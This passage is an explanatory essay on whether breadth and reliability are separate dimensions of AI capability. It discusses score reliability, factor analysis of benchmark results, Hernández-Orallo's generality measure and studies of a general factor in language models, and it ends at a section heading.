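# Are Breadth and Reliability Separate Dimensions of AI Capability?

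## What breadth, reliability and a general factor mean

Researchers measure AI capability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may have scores on dozens of benchmarks, from school mathematics to law exams to programming. In recent years, several groups have analyzed these scores the way psychologists analyze intelligence test results, looking for a few underlying abilities that account for them. Most find that a single factor, called the general factor, dominates. This finding alone does not show that AI capability is a single quantity, or that a model with more of it will both do more kinds of task and do them more dependably.

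A system can have breadth without reliability, or reliability without breadth. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do at a given level of difficulty. Reliability is how dependably it does the tasks it is able to do. This includes whether it gets the same result when someone runs the task again, whether it copes with a rewording or a broken tool, and whether its confidence drops when it is about to fail.

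A pocket calculator has almost no breadth, since it only does arithmetic, but it is reliable. It gives the same answer to the same sum every time, and when asked to divide by zero it displays an error instead of a made-up number. Leading language models have far more breadth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by the wide variety of tasks it can perform, and calls its performance "jagged". The systems surveyed could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, but struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors during long tasks.

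The calculator and the chatbot clearly differ in both breadth and reliability. But they are different kinds of machine, so comparing them shows little about language models, which developers build in broadly similar ways. Among language models, breadth and reliability might rise together so closely that one number could measure both. Whether they do is an empirical question, but it is hard to state precisely because two of its key terms have double meanings.

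### Reliable systems and reliable scores

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, based their account of reliability on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a failure can kill people. They study AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing code or managing a database. They use twelve metrics to measure four parts of an agent's reliability: consistency (the same behavior on repeated runs), robustness (stable performance when conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches results) and safety (limits on the damage when something goes wrong). They leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would look fine on average.

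Two agents can have the same average accuracy but differ in breadth and reliability. For example, agents A and B might each succeed on 80% of their attempts at a set of 100 tasks. A always succeeds on the same 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while B has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task. If each task is run five times, A succeeds on all five runs for 80 tasks, but B does so for only about 33 (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.328). A user can learn which tasks not to give A, but has to check all of B's work.

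Psychologists use "reliability" in a different sense. Score reliability is the share of the variation in test scores, across the people or systems tested, that is not measurement error. The idea goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who split each observed score (X) into a true score (T) and an error (E), and used parallel versions of a test to estimate the error (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*). In symbols, X = T + E, and score reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. If the errors on two parallel versions are unrelated, the correlation between the versions estimates this ratio.

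Spearman cared about error because it drags correlations down. Two abilities can go together perfectly and still show a feeble correlation if the tests of them are poor. The correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two score reliabilities:

r(true) = r(observed) / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman tested this correction with a shooting target made of numbered bands. A man and a woman each fired at the same series of numbers more than once. The numbers the man hit correlated 0.52 with the numbers the woman hit. But the man's own rounds correlated only 0.74 with each other, and the woman's only 0.36, so the corrected correlation was 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or 1.00. This matched the fact that they had aimed at exactly the same bands. The correction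 has its own error, however. In Spearman's school data it sometimes gave 1.01 or 1.04, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

A very reliable score can come from a very unreliable system. A language model that has an even chance of getting each question right, independently on every attempt, is about as inconsistent as a system can be. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, it will still score close to 50% each time, with a standard deviation between runs of about 1.6 percentage points. If scores on the leaderboard have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, error of that size makes up about 1% of the variance, so the score reliability is 0.99.

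Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), report a median score reliability of 0.97 for twelve benchmark tests. The comparable average in the manual of the Wechsler adult intelligence scale is 0.88, though they think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic in practice. They attribute the difference partly to test length, since their median test had 300 questions, and partly to language models not having the emotional and physical fluctuations that affect people. The length explanation seems safer. The 0.97 figure measures agreement among the parts of a test, so it doesn't show whether a model would give the same answers on a second run.

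*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, covers both meanings. One is whether an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task. The other is whether a ranking of agents would stay the same with a different sample of tasks, mix of difficulties or judge. It helps to use "reliability" for the system and "score reliability" for the test.

### General systems and general factors

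"General" also has two meanings. People call a system general when it can do many kinds of thing. A general factor is a pattern in the scores of many systems, in which those that do better on any one test tend to do better on all the others. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, where they call the general factor "a feature of the population sample" rather than a measure of how general any one agent is.

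An invented case makes it plain. Here are two groups of four systems, with their percentage scores on three tests.

| Group | System | Reading | Algebra | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weak | B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Weak | C | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Weak | D | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Strong | E | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Strong | F | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Strong | G | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Strong | H | 96 | 96 | 94 |

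In the weak group, every pair of tests correlates at exactly 1, so the general factor is as strong as possible, yet every system scores below 10% on every test. In the strong group, every system scores at least 94% on all three tests, but every correlation is exactly zero, so there is no general factor.

A correlation uses only each system's distance from the average on each test, so it doesn't reflect how high that average is. It also can't reflect a kind of task that every system fails completely, because scores that are all zero have no variation and cannot correlate with anything. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that test designers make this worse by removing very easy and very hard questions, which cannot separate one test-taker from another. They propose measuring a single system's generality from how its success falls as tasks get harder.

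### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row for each test-taker and one column for each test. The analyst standardizes each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation between two tests is the average, across all rows, of the product of their standardized scores. It is near 1 when the same test-takers do well on both, near 0 when the results have no linear relation, and negative when doing well on one goes with doing badly on the other.

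With p tests there are p(p − 1)/2 pairwise correlations. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports the results of 11 tests given to 217 adults in Ecuador. All 55 correlations were positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold.

The next step is a model of where the correlations come from:

x = Λθ + ε

For one test-taker, x is the list of standardized scores, and θ (theta) is that test-taker's standing on one or more latent variables, or factors. Nobody observes these factors directly, so the analyst infers them from the correlations between test scores. Λ (capital lambda) is the table of loadings, which show how strongly each test is related to each factor. ε (epsilon) is the remainder, which includes skills specific to one test and measurement error.

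The model assumes that the leftovers on different tests are uncorrelated with each other and with the factors, so any correlation between tests comes from the factors. With a single factor, the scores on tests i and j are λᵢθ + εᵢ and λⱼθ + εⱼ, and their correlation is the average of their product over all test-takers. The terms containing ε average to zero, and θ² averages 1 because θ, like the scores, has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two tests is therefore the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ.

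Suppose that reading and algebra correlate at 0.56, reading and coding at 0.48, and algebra and coding at 0.42. The rule gives the loadings. The square of reading's loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. Algebra's loading is then 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and coding's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. All three loadings are positive, so this is a general factor.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which is 64%, 49% and 36% for the three tests. Papers report the average of these shares, here about 50%, as the "variance explained". The other half of the variance comes from ε.

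Three tests are enough to estimate the loadings, but they provide almost no check on the model, because three loadings can reproduce nearly any three positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, and twelve tests have 66 correlations but only twelve loadings, so a single factor can fit badly. If it does, the analyst may add factors. One common choice is a bifactor model, in which each test depends on a general factor and at most one narrower factor that is uncorrelated with the general factor.

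Researchers sometimes use principal component analysis instead, which gives higher percentages. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, with the weights chosen to maximize its variance. The method has no separate ε term, so the component also includes some of the variance specific to each test and some of the error. In the three-test example, the first component accounts for 66% of the variance, compared with 50% for the factor.

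The gap is largest when there are few tests. If p tests all correlate at the same value r, a single factor explains a share r of the variance, while the first component explains (1 + (p − 1)r)/p. With four tests at r = 0.40, those shares are 40% and 55%. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, applied both methods to four mental tests from a large British health study and got the same two figures. With twelve tests at the same correlation, the component's share would be 45%. Even with four uncorrelated tests, the first component would explain 25%, so its percentage should be reported with the number of tests.

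The analyst must also choose how many factors to keep. Any table of real scores contains some correlation by chance, and parallel analysis allows for that. The analyst calculates the variance of each successive component, called its eigenvalue, on a scale where a single test has a variance of 1. In the three-test example, the eigenvalues are 1.98, 0.59 and 0.43. A computer then fills many tables of the same size with random numbers and calculates their eigenvalues, which average roughly 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 for 100 test-takers and three tests. The analyst keeps each factor in turn until a real eigenvalue no longer exceeds the matching random average. In this example, only the first factor is kept.

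Parallel analysis is useful, but Ilić and Gignac note that it picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. When they ran it on their benchmark scores, it indicated a single factor, but a single-factor model fitted the data poorly, and they moved to a bifactor model.

The table holds only one score for each system on each test, so it doesn't show how much that score would vary between runs. Any such variation is either part of the error term ε or has already averaged out over a thousand questions. A single strong factor in a table of accuracy scores is therefore no evidence that reliability belongs to the same dimension. To find out, researchers have to add measures of reliability to the table as separate columns, or record each run separately.

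### Spearman's schoolboys and the human reference values

Spearman arrived at the general factor in 1904 from correlations among six measures of boys at an English preparatory school: their places in classics, French, English and mathematics, their ability to tell two musical tones apart, and their ranking in music. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between music and pitch to 0.83 between classics and French. A single factor fits them closely. If the measures are given loadings on that factor from 0.96 for classics to 0.65 for music, the product of any two measures' loadings is within 0.06 of the correlation Spearman reported between them.

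Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that the rest of each is specific to it. This was a broad conclusion to draw from limited evidence, since the key correlations came from 22 boys who took music lessons at one small school. Later psychologists, including Cyril Burt and Louis Thurstone, found that tests also cluster into narrower groups. The general factor, known as g, remained as the top layer of a hierarchy.

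He also acknowledged exceptions, remarking in a footnote that the best musician in the school was far from standing high intellectually. A correlation measures a tendency across a whole group, and the calculation includes individuals who don't fit it.

Modern figures are lower than those from the preparatory school. According to Ilić and Gignac, human scores on a wide range of mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. The two ranges nearly coincide because the average correlation and the share of variance are about the same when loadings are roughly equal. The invented example above, with an average correlation of 0.49 and 50% of variance explained, is near the top of these human ranges.

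Other sources give slightly different estimates of how much variance the general factor explains. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40 to 60%, and describes the dispute over whether g causes test performance or only results from it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on Warne and Burningham's reanalysis of non-Western datasets, in which the first factor explained almost half the variance on average. The magazine cautioned that even if every dataset has a general factor, it need not be the same factor each time.

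These values also depend on who takes the tests and how well the tests are given. In the British health study, whose participants were aged 44 to 81, the general factor's share fell from 40% to about a third once Cox and colleagues corrected for age and sex. Selection can shrink a factor further. Among students tested at Columbia University, the average correlation between test scores and course marks was only 0.06. Spearman blamed this partly on the students being a select and therefore similar group, but more on the testing, which put each student through 22 tests in 45 minutes.

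The 40 to 50% figure for people is a reference point. If a general factor explained 70% of the variance in scores across some set of language models, that would not show that the models are more "generally intelligent" than people, because a more varied group of test-takers or a more similar set of tests could produce the same increase.

### Three meanings of "separable"

To say that breadth and reliability are separate dimensions could mean three things, and they call for different evidence.

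The weakest claim is that breadth and reliability differ by definition, so that knowing one does not fix the other. Rabanser and colleagues make this claim when they call their dimensions of reliability independent of raw capability. A highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one can be very reliable within its limits, as the calculator illustrates. But the two can vary separately only if the system sometimes fails. A system that succeeds on every attempt at every task must have consistent results, whereas one that succeeds half the time may always succeed on the same tasks and fail on the rest, or may have an even chance of success on every attempt.

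A stronger claim is that breadth and reliability are statistically separable, meaning that their correlation across a set of systems stays clearly below 1 after correction for measurement error. The correction matters because noise in either measure tends to lower the observed correlation. Suppose that breadth and reliability correlate at 0.60 in the raw data, and that the breadth scores, from large benchmarks, have a score reliability of 0.95. If the reliability measure has a score reliability of 0.90, Spearman's correction raises the correlation to 0.65, and the two are plainly distinct. If that measure comes from a handful of repeated runs and has a score reliability of only 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.87, and the case for two dimensions is much weaker.

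For anyone building these systems, the most important claim is causal, that someone can change either breadth or reliability without changing the other. A correlation between the two can neither establish this nor rule it out. Suppose a car maker fits bigger brakes to every model with a bigger engine. Engine power and braking correlate perfectly across its range, but a mechanic can still replace the brakes without touching the engine. Conversely, two qualities might correlate only weakly even though nobody knows how to improve one by itself.

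A developer might have a language model answer each question five times and return the majority answer. This should make the model more consistently right on questions it usually gets right (and more consistently wrong on those it usually gets wrong) without enabling it to do any new kind of task. Testing this requires an experiment that measures breadth and reliability in the same model before and after the change. A leaderboard that lists many different models, each with one score per test, doesn't provide that comparison.

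## Measuring a single system's generality apart from its capability

A developer who changes one system and wants to know whether it became more general needs a measure that works on a single system. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed one in 2021 that needs only the system's own results and a difficulty value for each task. A general factor can't serve this purpose because it describes a group of systems.

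Any system with limited resources will fail at some tasks, but failures on easy tasks count against its generality more than failures on hard ones. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses the example of a calculator, which seems general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for it. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not seem general, because it would fail on easy multiplications too.

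Similar scores on every test don't necessarily make a system general, though that might seem a simpler way to define generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with two invented agents that both average 0.625 over six tests. The first gets some marks on every test, so its scores have a variance of only 0.016. The second fails two tests completely, and its variance is 0.203. Judged by variance, the first agent is more general. But it fails every question from one of four subject areas, including the easy ones, while the second does well on easy questions from all four and fails as they get harder.

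### From a success curve to a number

An agent characteristic curve plots one system's success rate, ψ(h), against task difficulty, h. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh

Success rates have no units, so capability has the same units as difficulty. A system that succeeds on everything up to difficulty 5 and on nothing harder has a capability of 5. But so does one that succeeds half the time at every difficulty from 0 to 10. To tell them apart, the measure also has to reflect where on the scale the successes lie, which is the job of the first moment:

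M = ∫hψ(h)dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves, with each level of difficulty weighted equally. For a given capability, this average is lowest when the successes fill the easy end of the scale without gaps. They then run from 0 to Ψ and average Ψ/2, so M equals Ψ²/2. Moving any success to a harder task raises M above that minimum. Spread measures the excess:

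S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S. It is infinite for a system with no gaps, whose spread is zero.

Spread depends on how wide the difficulty scale is, so the authors also define a normalized version. On a scale from 0 to q, S² is 0 at best. It is Ψ(q − Ψ) if the success rate is the same at every difficulty, and 2Ψ(q − Ψ) if the system solves only the hardest tasks. Normalized generality, γ, gives these cases the values 1, 0 and −1. For anything in between, the analyst calculates D = 1 − S²/(Ψ(q − Ψ)), takes the square root of its size, and keeps its sign. (The published formula has a plain square root, which would not work for systems that do better on easy tasks.)

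Three invented systems, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10, show the whole range.

| System | What it solves | Ψ | M | S | 1/S | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Flat | Half at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reverse | Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

For Flat, the area is 10 × 0.5 = 5, the moment is 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25, and the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. A more realistic system, whose success rate falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 2.9 and its normalized generality is 0.82. The square root inflates low scores. A score of 0.31, for example, means that S² is only about 10% below that of a flat curve.

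The formulas do not require capability and generality to change together. If a system's whole curve moves two units to the right, and the system succeeds on every task in the two units added at the easy end, its capability rises by 2 and its spread stays the same. A perfectly general system is also easy to predict. If it solves one task, it solves every easier one, and the more capable of two such systems solves everything the other does.

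### Why the measure mixes breadth with consistency

Flat's curve fits two different kinds of system. Suppose half the tasks at every difficulty are about words and half are about shapes. One system always solves the word tasks and never solves the shape tasks, so it is narrow but completely consistent. The other has an even chance of solving any task on any attempt, so it can do both kinds of task but neither dependably. Both have a success rate of 0.5 at every difficulty, so they have the same capability, spread and generality.

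More ordinary curves have the same problem. For any curve that starts at 1 and never rises, ψ(h) can be treated as the chance that the system's limit lies above h. The capability is then the mean of the limit, and the spread is its standard deviation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for normally distributed limits.

The limit can vary between kinds of task, which is a matter of breadth, and from run to run, which is a matter of consistency. If all kinds of task are equally common at each difficulty, S² is the variance between kinds plus the average variance between runs. A system with a standard deviation of 3 between kinds and 4 between runs has a spread of 5, as does a system with 4 between kinds and 3 between runs.

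*I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a set of working notes, discusses an earlier measure from psychology, Lumsden's "person reliability", which describes how much a person's ability fluctuates during a test. If the fluctuations have a standard deviation of σ, person reliability is 1/σ. For a curve of that shape, generality is also 1/σ.

The notes deal with this by removing inconsistency before drawing the curve. A task counts as solved only if the system's expected success on it reaches a threshold, such as 70%. The words-only system keeps its capability of 5 because it always succeeds on half the tasks. The coin-flipping system solves nothing and has a capability of 0. But with a threshold of 50%, it would solve everything and have a capability of 10, so the result depends heavily on the threshold the analyst chooses.

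The threshold also requires many runs of each task. With five runs, a system that solves a task half the time has a 19% chance of succeeding at least four times and passing the 70% threshold. The 2021 definition leaves out the threshold and plots average performance.

An earlier formula by Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo has the opposite weakness. It adds up the variance of a system's results within each level of difficulty and defines generality as 1 divided by that sum. If each result is an average over many runs, the coin-flipper scores 0.5 on every task, has no variance and counts as perfectly general. The words-only system has a variance of 0.25 at every level, so the formula separates the two. But it also gives Reverse infinite generality, because Reverse's results are identical within each level.

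The 2021 curve can separate breadth from consistency only where the success rate is 0 or 1. Step must be perfectly consistent, because at each difficulty it either always succeeds or always fails. For any system with success rates in between, distinguishing the two requires repeated runs and a way to separate variation across tasks from variation across runs.

### Results for people, animals and programs

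Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to several existing sets of results. In the cases below, they took difficulty from the tasks themselves.

| Test | Test-takers | Difficulty | Mean γ | Correlation of γ with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the pattern | 0.41 | 0.32 |
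| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odor memory | 10 rats | Number of odors to remember | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Similar flowers of other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |

In the maze study, each participant tried to find the route that collected the most dots in each of 23 mazes. People who could solve harder mazes were no more or less likely to have an orderly curve. About 13% had a normalized generality below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. The authors suggest that these people may have used strategies suited to only some mazes, such as always grabbing the nearest dots. With 23 mazes each, though, some people would probably fall below zero by chance.

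Measurement error could be hiding a relation between capability and generality, but only a weak one. Even if both measures had a score reliability of just 0.25, Spearman's correction would raise the correlation from 0.03 to only 0.12. In the same data, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance between mazes, yet some individuals scored as very general.

The letter-series task was to continue or complete a sequence of letters. The authors based difficulty on the length and running time of a program that could generate the sequence. Among the 48 people alone, mean normalized generality was 0.45 and its correlation with capability was 0.36, so better solvers tended to be more general. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached capabilities of 11 to 12 but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that followed such progressions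 and missed simple ones that didn't.

Some other programs in this test printed the same letter whatever the series. They were perfectly consistent, so most of them had low generality only because they were narrow. (The program that always printed "a" did better because "a" was the answer to a few easy series.) We can't be as certain of the cause from the people's curves, because someone who got half the medium series right might have missed a certain type of pattern or lost concentration now and then.

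The same question applies to the rats. Each had to pick out a new odor from those it had already met, up to 72 in all, and most had nearly flat curves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that a rat may do very well on some trials and very badly on others of the same difficulty. But a rat with the same moderate chance of success on every trial would produce an identical curve.

In the object recognition test, people, monkeys and neural networks saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear images matched it. The correlation of 0.92 is by far the highest in the table, but it should be given little weight. It is based on only eight points, because the results of 1,472 people are combined into one point and those of five macaques into another. The authors also warn that the range of difficulty was small and that the setup may have caused the correlation.

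Across the remaining tests, which included chess programs, video games and great apes, the correlation between capability and generality ranged from −0.17 to 0.32, so the two are loosely related in most of these data. This supports measuring them separately, but because generality combines breadth with consistency, the result doesn't show whether those two go together. None of the test-takers were chatbots, and other researchers have since drawn success curves for current language models.

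### The link to item response theory

Item response theory uses similar curves. In its common two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A person with an ability of 4 has an even chance on a question of difficulty 4. Holding θ fixed and plotting P against b gives an agent characteristic curve.

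But the discrimination parameter a describes the question. If all the questions have the same discrimination, every test-taker's curve falls equally steeply, and one person can't be more general than another. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo therefore propose generality as the test-taker's counterpart to discrimination. They applied it to two collections of video games and found correlations between ability and generality of −0.16 for Atari games and −0.03 for entries to a general game-playing competition. They took this as a sign that progress on these games had not reduced generality.

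The theory also estimates ability and difficulty together from one table of results. This usually takes hundreds of test-takers, and adding more can change everyone's scores. The 2021 measure starts from known difficulties and makes no assumption about the curve's shape, so it can be used with one system and as few as five tasks.

Generality in individuals can also produce a general factor in a group. The 2018 notes describe a group of perfectly general systems whose capabilities follow the same normal distribution as task difficulty. Scores on two individual tasks then correlate at about 0.47 on average. When tasks are grouped at random into tests, scores on the tests correlate above 0.99.

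The reverse does not follow. Hernández-Orallo points out that adding a different amount of random error to each copy of one perfect system could produce a perfect general factor. The copies would have the same breadth and differ only in how often they make errors. A strong general factor could therefore, in principle, reflect differences in reliability.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

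Spearman noticed that the general factor seemed weaker among abler people. In one comparison, the average correlation between mental tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal-ability group. This pattern became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One explanation is that a weakness in some central process holds back everything a person does, while people without that weakness can be better at some skills than others.

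The finding may instead come from the tests. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) reviews the dispute. The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that the abler groups also varied less, which leaves less variance for a general factor to explain. When Fogarty and Stankov gave their abler group harder problems in 1995, the effect disappeared, and that group had the higher correlations.

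Hernández-Orallo looked for the law in 23 programs from the general game-playing competition. They had played 49 games with five levels each and attempted each level five times, for a total of 28,175 trials. When each level of each game was treated as a task, the average correlation between tasks was 0.106, so the programs had only a weak general factor. More capable groups of programs did not have lower correlations. A second experiment, with simple programs acting in artificial grid worlds, also found no sign of the law. A modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed in the first study, because it had only 23 programs.

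Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested a different version of the law in 2021, asking whether more capable individuals are less general. Only the iris classifiers gave a clearly negative correlation, and only with one of the two difficulty measures. These results do not refute Spearman's observation, which was about correlations within groups. The 2018 notes explain how both could be true. If highly general people take a test that is easy for the more able group, nearly everyone in that group passes most questions. The correlations then shrink even though nobody has become less general.

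### The choice of difficulty scale

In the iris results, measured capability and generality depend on how difficulty is defined. The classifiers used four measurements of each flower to sort 150 irises into three species. One definition treats a flower as hard if many of the ten flowers most like it belong to other species, and the other treats it as hard if a decision tree needs many steps to classify it. Switching definitions changed the correlation between capability and generality from −0.32 to 0.11, although the classifiers' answers stayed the same. It also made a simpler statistical method the most capable classifier, in place of a neural network.

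Stretching a scale can change the measurements even if the tasks stay in the same order. Suppose an analyst relabels each difficulty h as h²/10, which leaves the ends of the scale at 0 and 10. Step, Flat and Reverse all had a capability of 5 before, but now have 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Their normalized generality remains 1, 0 and −1. For the system with the straight-line curve, normalized generality falls from 0.82 to 0.77, so in these examples generality changes less than capability does.

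A scale with natural units, such as the number of items to hold in memory, gives capability a clearer meaning. Most tasks have no such scale, and the difficulty labels that designers attach can be useless. In the game-playing competition, a game's level number had a correlation of only −0.03 with the programs' average success.

Researchers can instead estimate difficulty from how other systems perform, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did for chess by using each opponent's final score. But this makes the measure depend on a population again. Adding many copies of an unusual specialist would make the tasks it solves look easy and make the other systems look specialized.

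### Generality as a replacement for intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI evaluation should rest on generality and drop the idea of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence testing, of which they think only generality is needed. "Generality" is the assumption that a system should do well across many tasks, "stability" that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and "realism" that a real inner quality called intelligence explains success.

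They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimizes for all three sports and succeeds. Another focuses on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence", but that doesn't fit the conflicting demands of the sports. The example shows that someone can aim for broad performance without believing in a hidden ability, but it isn't evidence against such an ability, because the authors choose how each robot performs.

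Their evidence from real models is that rankings on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often treated as an intelligence test, differ from rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is a good reason not to treat a puzzle score as a measure of everything, but it is weaker evidence against a common ability. Even if a general factor explained half the variance, many pairs of models would still rank in a different order on two tests.

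The proposal also has trouble defining its main term. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over a range of tasks. They then argue, correctly, that an average is not enough, because two systems with equal averages can fail on opposite ends of the difficulty scale. For this they turn to agent characteristic curves, but their formula for spread differs from the 2021 one:

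S² = ∫(h − h̄)²ψ(h)dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. This formula gives both Step and Reverse a spread of 3.2, so it doesn't distinguish a system that solves only easy tasks from one that solves only hard ones. A system that solved everything from 0 to 10 would have a spread of 9.1 and would count as less general than either. The 2021 formula gives that system a spread of zero.

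Their conclusion describes generality as "the breadth and consistency of performance across tasks". Neither their average nor their spread separates breadth from consistency, for the same reason that the 2021 measure doesn't. The words-only system and the coin-flipper get the same average and the same spread.

Scoring different kinds of task separately makes breadth easier to see. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, takes this approach. The EU's AI Act places duties on makers of models with "significant generality", and the study proposes testing for this in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Two of its four authors also worked on the 2021 measure.

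The method used to combine the four scores determines how much a weak area counts. A model that scores 5 in every area and one that scores 8, 8, 2 and 2 both have an arithmetic mean of 5. The uneven model's score falls to 4 with the geometric mean and 3.2 with the harmonic mean. Burden and colleagues compare all three means but leave the choice of mean and pass mark open.

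## Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Factor analysis needs scores from many models on the same tests. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, published such scores on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models. Two studies in 2023 used public scores to look for a general factor in language models and reached opposite conclusions.

### One factor or three

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analyzed all 1,232 models then on the leaderboard. Most of the tests came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, including virology and world religions. Ilić dropped every exam on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, since guessing gives about 25%. The remaining 22 tests had an average correlation of 0.84 with one another, and one factor explained 85.4% of their variance. The figures were almost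 identical for 88 models on GLUE, an older set of ten language tests.

Parallel analysis of the leaderboard scores indicated two factors, but Ilić kept one. The second would have explained less than two more percentage points of the variance, correlated at 0.80 with the first, and was the main factor for only one test, TruthfulQA. Ilić also drew two non-overlapping sets of ten tests, extracted a factor from each, and compared the models' scores on the two factors. The correlation averaged 0.99 over 100 such draws, so the factor doesn't depend on any particular test. It might still depend on the type of test, because nearly every test in the pool was a set of four-option questions from the same benchmark.

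Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, concluded that these capabilities are "not monolithic". They had only 29 models but a more varied set of 27 tasks from the HELM test collection, including summarizing news articles, solving math problems and predicting the next piece of a text. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a procedure that weighs fit against simplicity, they found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (the skill of predicting text). These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or 82% in total (the individual figures are rounded).

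The three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and analysts usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few AI models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples. This also produced three factors and grouped the tasks in much the same way.

The reasoning factor depends heavily on two models. InstructGPT davinci-002 and davinci-003, two versions of the same OpenAI model, are 3.1 and 3.6 standard deviations above average in reasoning in the paper's listed scores. No other model is above 1.04. These two models account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores.

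Even so, instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests) correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with language modeling (−0.50). This pattern is hard to explain with a single ability that rises or falls as a whole.

Three factors and one general factor can both describe the same table of scores. When correlations are unequal, the first principal component's share of the variance is at least (1 + (p − 1)r)/p, where p is the number of tasks and r is their average correlation. For 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56, the minimum is 58%. The three factors were also correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modeling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modeling. A factor analysis of these three correlations gives a general factor with loadings of about 1.00 for comprehension,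 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modeling, though the correlations are too uncertain to make these loadings reliable.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) set out to predict how models would do on complex tasks from their scores on simple ones. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the scores. The second emphasized math and coding, so a model that scores high on it is better at those skills than its overall level would suggest. The third mostly reflected programming. Ruan and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

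### The bifactor model of 591 models

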